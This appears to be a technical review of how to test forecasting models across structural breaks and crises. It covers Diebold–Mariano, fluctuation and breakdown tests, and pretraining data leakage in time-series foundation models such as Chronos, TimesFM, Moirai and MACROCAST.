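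Even for these 300 months, shifts in the loss difference between regimes affect the test by raising σ̂. Without them, t would have been about −3.5. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that when the expected loss difference varies over time, the test's false-positive rate falls to zero in very long samples. The test is then too cautious about differences in average accuracy over the sample, though analysts can still easily read too much into its result when judging future accuracy.

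### Following performance through time

An average can hide a change in which forecaster is better. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi addressed this in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* with the fluctuation test, which calculates the statistic in a moving window of k forecasts:

Fₛ = (1/(σ̂√k)) Σ dⱼ

The sum covers the k dates centred on date s, and the test uses the largest absolute value of Fₛ. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the critical value is higher too, at 3.01 when the window covers 30% of the forecasts. In the three-regime example, a window of 90 months would typically give an Fₛ of −4.8 in the first regime and +2.4 in the third. The test would detect the model's early success but probably not its later failure.

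Rossi gives the example of a model that predicts the pound-dollar exchange rate from the difference between British and American interest rates. Over the whole period from 1973, its mean squared error was 0.0249, compared with 0.0245 for a random walk, and standard tests showed no significant difference. The fluctuation test showed that the model was better than the random walk in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

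A similar moving test can check one forecaster for systematic errors. It found evidence of them in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, which easily passed a full-sample test (p = 0.81) because the errors from periods when they were too low and too high cancelled out.

Iacone and colleagues note that false-positive rates are inaccurate in finite samples when windows cover only 10% of the sample, while long windows make brief differences harder to detect. Giacomini and Rossi proposed a separate test for a single large reversal. It searches for the date that best divides the loss differences into two parts with different means.

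A larger change can be harder to detect because it also increases the estimated long-run variance. Casini and Perron report that the fluctuation test has this problem. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying ordinary structural-break tests to the loss differences instead.

### Tests for forecast breakdown

A forecast-breakdown test examines one model instead of comparing two. Casini's *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) defines the surprise loss as the loss on a new forecast minus the model's average loss on its training data. If performance is stable, surprise losses should average zero. Giacomini and Rossi's 2009 test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

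A breakdown doesn't always mean the model is wrong. In the earlier AR(1) example, the average surprise loss would be 1 after the level break and 9 after the variance break, even though refitting would help only after the level break. Casini and Perron therefore advise analysts to find the source of a breakdown before abandoning a model. Overfitting can also cause a breakdown when there is no structural break, because it makes the training error too low.

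The result also depends on where the analyst splits the training data from the test data. The 2009 test in effect checks for a change in average loss at that date, and it loses power if the change comes at another time. Casini and Perron describe later versions that search over many dates. Another version, by Casini, compares neighbouring short blocks of the test period and was better at detecting brief instability in simulations.

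### When a break lasts only a few quarters

Iacone and colleagues show that a sufficiently large shock can destroy the power of the Diebold–Mariano test. Suppose one loss difference has an enormous value D and the other T − 1 are negligible. The mean is D/T. The standard deviation is about D/√T, so the standard error is also about D/T, and t stays close to 1, below the critical value of 1.96, however large D is.

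The same thing happens if one forecaster is better at all the other dates, because the shock outweighs those differences too. Iacone and colleagues add that a shock has little effect on the test in large samples if it is small relative to √T. The fluctuation test has the same weakness. With a window covering 30% of the sample, a single huge shock pushes its statistic towards 1/√0.3 = 1.83, well below 3.01.

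Iacone and colleagues propose two alternatives. When the date of the crisis is known, the S test, adapted from a 2003 method by Donald Andrews, measures how far the crisis loss difference lies from the average. The result is significant at the 5% level if the squared distance exceeds 95% of those in the stable period. The MAX procedure, for a crisis with an unknown date, splits the sample into an early stretch, assumed stable, and a later one. It signals instability if the largest squared loss difference falls in the later stretch. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is roughly the later stretch's share of the sample.

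A simulation study tested these methods on 10,000 samples of 80 forecasts each. Two forecasters saw the same predictor with random measurement error, and the second forecaster's error variance was higher for all or part of the sample. The table shows how often each method detected a difference.

| Second forecaster's measurement error | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
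| 4 times the variance, all 80 periods | 100% | 99% | 5% | 6% |
| 4 times the variance, last 20 periods | 55% | 88% | 15% | 15% |
| 4 times the variance, last period only | 5% | 3% | 43% | 34% |
| 8 times the variance, last period only | 3% | 2% | 67% | 61% |

When there was no difference, every method gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. The S test and MAX procedure therefore had essentially no power against a constant difference, and the other two methods had essentially none against a difference in a single period.

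The study then compares nowcasts of quarterly US nominal GDP growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a benchmark that always predicts zero growth. This benchmark is deliberately poor, so a useful test should reject the hypothesis that the two are equally accurate. The study labels the average errors below as RMSEs, but they are consistent with its other figures only if they are mean squared errors.

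| Period | Survey MSE | Zero-growth MSE | Diebold–Mariano | Most negative fluctuation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 Q1 to 2019 Q4 | 0.37 | 1.66 | −7.27 | −5.83 |
| 2000 Q1 to 2020 Q3 | 0.59 | 3.77 | −1.92 | −2.49 |

Adding three quarters of 2020 increased the survey's average advantage from 1.29 to 3.18, but neither the Diebold–Mariano test (critical values ±2.03) nor the fluctuation test (±3.01) remained significant. The standard error implied by the Diebold–Mariano statistic rose about ninefold, from 0.18 to 1.66. A similar increase in standard error may help explain why large differences in the unemployment study were not significant.

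The MAX procedure detected the crisis because the largest loss difference in 2020 was 16 times as large as any earlier one. The S test also detected the crisis, except in a version that used the crisis quarters to estimate the dependence between loss differences.

Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding short periods of extreme instability when comparing average accuracy. This would restore the clear result for 2000 to 2019. The crisis then needs its own analysis, and the two alternatives can show only that the loss difference was unusual, not that the survey would do equally well in another crisis, because 2020 is a single observation.

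### The next regime may be different

Both the coin-toss count and the confidence interval for three regimes assume that past and future regimes are drawn from the same population. That assumption may be too optimistic. Rossi cites research by Goyal and Welch on models that forecast how much more shares return than a safe investment. Most of the models that had worked in the past, especially during the oil shock of the early 1970s, later forecast less accurately than the historical average did.

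Such changes happen partly because people respond to past regimes. Rossi quotes the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adjust their decisions when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. In financial markets, investors who exploit a successful forecasting rule can also remove the pattern it relies on.

Xue (2026), in *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, makes the objection formal. Suppose a series depends on two components, each with a variance of 1:

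y = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + ε

In electricity prices, for example, the components could be demand and the output of wind and solar power. Let a model's weights differ from the true ones by Δ₁ and Δ₂, and let ρ be the correlation between the components. The model's expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

Δ₁² + Δ₂² + 2ρΔ₁Δ₂

If the true weights are both 1 and the model uses 1.5 and 0.5, this equals 0.5(1 − ρ). It is only 0.01 when ρ = 0.98, but rises to 0.875 if ρ falls to −0.75 in a second regime. A test within the first regime would barely distinguish this model from the correct one, although their errors would be very different in the second.

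Xue argues that searching for the best validation score makes this worse. The winning score is too low by an amount proportional to

√(2 ln M / T_eff)

where M is the number of candidates and T_eff is the effective number of independent observations. Going from 10 candidates to 100 multiplies the bias by 1.4. Having 3 effective observations instead of 300 multiplies it by 10.

Xue trained 96 versions of four neural forecasters on simulated data. Their ranking by historical error was almost unrelated to their ranking after the components separated, with a rank correlation of 0.08. The model with the lowest historical error had an MSE of 0.0375 before the shift and 0.633 after it, while another model's MSE rose from 0.0446 to 0.262.

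### How far the argument reaches

The two models in the formula are indistinguishable only if ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.98 and a noise variance of 1, about 1,500 independent errors would give an expected Diebold–Mariano statistic of 1.96. In a regime with ρ = −0.75, about 25 would be enough. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a test within one regime. A hold-out from a past regime in which the components moved differently can reveal the wrong weights, but not a reliance on relationships that have held in every regime so far.

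The formula also assumes that the true weights stay the same while the correlation changes. If a structural break changes the weights, even a model that had learned the old ones perfectly will fail, and no test on past data could have identified the right model for the new regime.

Historical error was also of some use in Xue's experiments. In the simulated data, choosing the model with the lowest historical error from all 96, instead of one at random, reduced the average MSE after the shift from 0.760 to 0.633. Choosing from only 16 models did slightly better, at 0.606. In German electricity data from 2012 to 2017, historical error correctly ranked models that used demand and renewable output above those that used only past prices.

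Xue proposes specifying in advance which relationships should last. The electricity model relies on the link between prices and demand net of wind and solar power. It also adds a learned correction, and a test reduces that correction when the inputs move outside their usual range. After renewable output rose, the model's MSE was 0.178, compared with 0.210 for a search over 120 forecasting rules and 0.417 for a standard neural model. Without the test, the proposed model's MSE was 0.424.

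Xue reports a significant difference from the rule search (p = 0.003), based on five runs with different random seeds. Using different seeds shows how much the results vary when the models are retrained, but all five runs cover the same change in the same market, so they provide only one observation about regime changes in general.

### Failed tests and simulated breaks

Failing a regime test counts against a model, even if passing one proves little. In the three-regime example, the loss in the third regime was three standard errors from zero, so the 100 months are good evidence that the model did worse there, regardless of what happens later.

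A failure can also be more informative than a pass. Suppose a robust model beats the benchmark in 90% of regimes and a fragile one in 50%, and an analyst initially considers the two equally likely. The probability that the model is robust rises to 64% after one pass and 85% after three, but falls to 17% after a single failure. Under these assumed rates, one failure is almost as strong evidence as three passes. The analyst should also check the regime-by-regime matrix to see whether a model trained on the regime where this one failed could have done better. A failure in a regime that is unlikely to return may matter less for the model's future use.

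Simulated breaks can provide far more test results than historical ones. An analyst can also change the size, date or type of break while keeping everything else fixed, as in the SynForecast experiments. A model that handles a simple level shift badly gives reason to doubt its forecasts in a real crisis, and the simulations may show which kinds of break it handles poorly.

Repeating a simulation thousands of times makes its result more precise, but doesn't make the simulated breaks more like real ones. The designer's choices can also favour a particular model. For example, Xue's simulated series combine components much as the proposed model assumes. After the shift, that model's MSE was 84% lower than the rule search's in the simulated data, but only 15% lower in the German electricity market.

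## Do blocked splits work for models pretrained on historical data?

A blocked split tests a pretrained model on an unseen regime only if that regime was also missing from its pretraining data. For most such models, analysts can neither control nor check what the pretraining data included.

A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained once on a large collection of series, called the corpus. In zero-shot forecasting, users give the model recent values of a new series, called the context, and it returns a forecast without further training. Examples include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) reports that TimesFM has 200 million parameters and was trained on about 100 billion observations.

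### A hold-out doesn't reach the corpus

An analyst can hold out the Great Recession from a regression tree by deleting those months from the training data and refitting it. With a foundation model, the analyst can only delete them from the context. The weights still reflect whatever the pretraining corpus contained from 2008, and retraining a large network without those months costs too much for most users.

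Checking the corpus is also difficult. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of most of the models it tests have not published exact cutoff dates. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tests, relies on developers to report any overlap with their training data because detecting it automatically is an unsolved problem. Economic and financial series make up at most 0.09% of the observations in all but one of the corpora that the volatility study could count. But Carriero and colleagues put Moirai 2.0's corpus at 27 billion observations, and 0.09% of that would be about 24 million values, or 50,000 monthly series of 40 years each.

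Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish two kinds of leakage from pretraining. If an analyst tests a model on US unemployment in 2008 and 2009, leakage is direct when the pretraining corpus contains that series for those months. It is indirect when the corpus contains only related series from the same months, such as Canadian unemployment or US industrial production. The recession affected all of these series, so a model trained on some of them through the downturn may identify the lead-up to it in another. Both kinds of leakage come from the pretraining corpus, so the analyst can't remove them by adding a gap to the split or widening its blocks.

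### Evidence that leakage can help

Meyer and colleagues traced 401 data sets through the published descriptions of 22 foundation models. Only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. One set of Australian electricity data was in the pretraining corpus of some models and in the zero-shot tests of others. Overlaps are easy to miss because repositories rename, rescale and resample the same data.

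Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment with public transport in Madrid as an example of indirect leakage. The model forecast metro use without having trained on it. Its mean absolute error was 439 when its bus, road and train training data stopped before the test period, and 248 when that data continued through it.

They then ran their own test on the stock market crash of 2020. They trained a small network on 484 series, including seven share indices from outside the test, to forecast the S&P 500. In one version the index data stopped at the end of 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error was about 217 points without the 2020 data and 190 with them, a reduction of 12%. After that, the two versions were equally accurate.

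The network with the 2020 data did better in eight of ten training runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 2% to 23%. This interval covers only the variation from retraining, and all ten runs concern the same crash. The network with the 2020 data also had its settings tuned on the second half of that year, which may have contributed to its advantage.

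To examine direct leakage, Meyer and colleagues use results from a 2024 comparison of two versions of Moirai, one of which had trained on some of the test data. That version's average percentage error was 8 points lower at short horizons and 29 points lower at long ones. These averages call for caution because six pairs of figures appear under two different data sets, which suggests a copying error. The two versions also trained on different corpora, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

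Meyer and colleagues propose two requirements for a fair test. The first is that developers should be free to pretrain on any data, because nobody can enforce a restriction. The second is that every test observation should be more recent than all the data used to train the models being compared. The second requirement rules out both 2008 and 2020 as test periods for a model pretrained on recent data.

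### How much contamination was worth to Chronos

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured how much a released model benefits from direct leakage. They used daily records from rain gauges in one US national network, some of which are in the Chronos corpus and some of which are not. Both groups cover 2010 to 2014, and each test window has 512 days of context and 64 days to forecast. They matched 299 of 300 test windows, value by value, to the released training files.

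The forecasts were scored by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives the observed values a higher probability. The gauges in the Chronos corpus were harder to forecast. A Chronos model with 46 million parameters had an average loss of 139.7 on those gauges and 134.7 on the others. Models from three other families, whose published corpora don't list either group, also had higher losses on the gauges in the Chronos corpus.

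After adjusting for the difficulty of each window, Yang and colleagues estimated that the loss was still 3.2 higher for gauges in the corpus, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to +12.9. The data are therefore consistent with an advantage from having seen the gauges of at most 6.5, or 4.8% of the average loss. Across four sizes of Chronos, this upper limit was 4.8% to 5.2%. It rose to between 5.2% and 5.7% when they resampled nearby gauges together, and a comparison with the other families gave 5.8%. These limits are low partly because the observed loss was higher for gauges in the corpus. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the true advantage was at least 11.5%.

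To find out when contamination does help, Yang and colleagues inserted rainfall windows into a small corpus and continued training six models on it. The insertions were exact copies of a test window, near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, or blends of the test window with another. The table shows the smallest number of exposures at which a model forecast the original window detectably better than windows it had never seen. They tested exposure counts from 10 to 320 in this run.

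| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher numbers |
| Moirai, small | none | none | none |

Exact copies inserted into the training data reduced the smaller Chronos model's loss by 2.2% after 10 exposures and 17% after 20, beyond the general improvement from training. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared in unblended form only about once during Chronos's original pretraining, which would explain why they found no advantage on the real gauges. The inserted copies made up 19% of the small corpus and were the last data used in training, so memorisation in ordinary pretraining probably takes more exposures.

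Meyer and colleagues treat a data set as unusable for comparisons once any model has trained on it, but this direct leakage seems to have changed Chronos's scores on rainfall little. We can learn much less about indirect leakage from these results, because both groups of gauges had neighbours in the corpus that recorded the same storms, so any benefit from those neighbours cancels out of the comparison.

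A network may also memorise a recession more easily than a rain gauge's readings, because even if it is trained on each economic series only once, the 2020 collapse could appear in thousands of them. TimesFM's response to near-duplicates makes this plausible, though neither study measured this effect in a released model.

Leakage may also matter more for general language models used as forecasters. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) splits a test period at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Both models' errors were about 13% higher after that date. Errors changed by less than 2% for two time-series models that had not trained on the test data from either period, so the later months were probably not much harder to forecast.

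### MACROCAST and data as first published

Statistical agencies also revise economic data as fuller information arrives. Each new vintage, meaning the set of figures available on a particular date, can change old values as well as add new ones. Carriero and colleagues cite average revisions to GDP growth of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. Even a corpus that stopped in September 2008 would therefore leak later information if it used today's figures for that year.

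Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST, a foundation model with only one million parameters, to avoid this. They pretrained it on roughly ten million simulated series, which took about a day on one graphics processor. For each month from August 1999 to December 2024, they fitted standard economic models to the US data published by that date and simulated new series from those models. They then trained the pretrained network further on these simulations and on resampled stretches of the same data. This step takes nine minutes, so they could repeat it for every month.

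The table gives each model's RMSE divided by that of an AR(1), so a value below 1 means the model had a lower RMSE than the AR(1). The rows for all series and for housing show medians. Carriero and colleagues measured errors against the figures published about six months after each target date.

| Target and horizon | MACROCAST | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 123 series, 1 month | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
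| All 123 series, 12 months | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.003 |
| Payroll employment, 1 month | 0.747 | 0.849 | 0.807 |
| Unemployment rate, 1 month | 0.958 | 0.811 | 0.817 |
| Housing series, 1 month | 0.959 | 0.884 | 0.912 |
| Housing series, 12 months | 0.921 | 0.762 | 0.792 |

MACROCAST is about as accurate as Chronos-2 on the typical series, although neither improves much on the AR(1). MACROCAST is clearly better for employment and clearly worse for housing and for unemployment one month ahead. The gaps where it does worse don't cleanly measure how much accuracy a model loses by avoiding leakage, because Chronos-2 has 120 times as many parameters and may have trained on some of the test data.

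MACROCAST's largest gains came around the financial crisis of 2008–2009. Its weights at each date reflected only data published by then, so this is a fair test of how well it forecast an unseen recession. However, its weights were updated with each new vintage, so the result doesn't show how a frozen model would have performed. It also forecast the federal funds rate less accurately than the AR(1) when interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023. Carriero and colleagues excluded all forecasts for January to June 2020, so their results don't measure its accuracy during the initial pandemic shock.

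Even this design involves some hindsight. Later data informed which series were excluded and how the rest were transformed, a deviation that Carriero and colleagues describe as minor. The simulated pretraining series also include sudden steps and regime switches, and the researchers who chose these features already knew about 2008 and 2020.

### Zero-shot forecasts of New Zealand's GDP

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested three families of pretrained models on New Zealand's economy from 1999 to 2024, forecasting annual growth one quarter ahead. The table shows the scaled error (MASE) for national GDP, with one size of Chronos and one of Moirai. The scale differs between periods, so errors can be compared between models within a period, but not between periods.

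| Model | Whole sample | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to Q3 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ARIMA | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| TimeGPT | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2.52 |
| Chronos, small | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Moirai, base | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Forecasts that repeated the last value were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points in the pandemic years, compared with 1.4 over the whole sample. TimeGPT, a commercial model from Nixtla, did slightly better than this baseline during the pandemic and far worse afterwards. Chronos did moderately better during the pandemic, but the difference was not significant. Moirai's error was less than a third of ARIMA's, a significant difference (p = 0.017), but the result is based on 12 quarters of a single crisis.

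Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that foundation models can cope with changes of regime, but acknowledge that the pretraining data may have included the test series. All three pretraining corpora include economic or financial series, and most of the test period predates the models. The size of Moirai's advantage is another reason for doubt, because a newer Moirai model barely improved on an AR(1) for the typical US series in the MACROCAST study.

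Memorisation can't easily explain all of Moirai's lead, because the model also led in 2023 and 2024, and some of those quarters may postdate its training. But without knowing what its training data contained, nobody can treat the pandemic results as a test on an unseen regime.

The study also compares Moirai with two models from New Zealand's central bank. Moirai had an RMSE of 0.27 for quarterly growth, compared with 0.49 and 0.63 for the bank's models. The bank's forecasts used the data available at the time, while Moirai may have had revised figures. All three significance tests use ARIMA as the benchmark, so they don't show whether Moirai differs from the bank's models.

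### Testing on data that didn't exist yet

The simplest way to meet Meyer and colleagues' second requirement is to test on data recorded after the models' release. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 13 forecasters on seven groups of series, using data from 1 January 2026 onward, after every pretrained model they tested had been released. Pretrained models performed best in five groups. For electricity, a classical method ranked first but was not significantly better than the leading pretrained models. For exchange rates, no method was clearly better than the others.

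The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Such data make up most of the TimesFM corpus, and TimesFM's advantage over Chronos was much larger on Wikipedia than elsewhere. Testing on a later period therefore stops a model from using memorised outcomes, but not from benefiting from training on similar series. That may be a legitimate benefit of pretraining, but an analyst shouldn't expect it to extend to a field unlike the training data. All the forecasts start from the same date, so the study can't show how the models handle a change of regime.

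In a live test, models must submit forecasts before the outcomes exist. This is stricter than testing on recent data. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) notes this about its own recent hold-out, where the models made their forecasts after the outcomes were known. *TS-Arena* (2025) has run more than 5,000 live rounds on 186 energy series.

A live test can give clean evidence about a structural break only if a break happens during the test. Comparisons can also be unfair because models that join at different times are tested on different periods, as *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) notes. A model that joined just after a crash would not be scored on the months when its competitors made their largest errors.

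With date-limited pretraining, developers can test models on past crises instead of waiting for the next one. They can train one model on data published up to 2007 and another on data up to 2019, then test each on the crisis that followed. This comes closest to a regime hold-out, but the record still contains only a few crises. It also tests smaller, specially trained models rather than the released ones most people use.

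### Adding breaks to a series

Researchers can test a released model immediately by adding artificial breaks to a series, as Sprangers and colleagues did for models trained from scratch. If they generate the altered values after the model's release, those values can't be in its training data. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, updating part of a network during the test helped with gradual drift, but errors stayed large after abrupt switches. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) proposes simpler tests, such as continuing a constant line, where a failure is easy to interpret.

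*Position* (2026) recommends measuring how many observations a model needs after a break before its error returns to its pre-break size. This distinguishes a model that adapts within a few months from one that keeps forecasting the old regime, a difference that an average error can hide. The measure works for a change in the level of the series, since even a model with fixed weights can adapt as new values fill its context. If the variance of the shocks rises permanently, however, even a perfect model's error stays higher, so the measure fails.

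Artificial breaks may not resemble a real crisis, and the model may have seen similar ones in pretraining. MACROCAST was trained on simulated series with sudden steps, so good performance on another simulated step would be weak evidence that it can handle a new kind of break.
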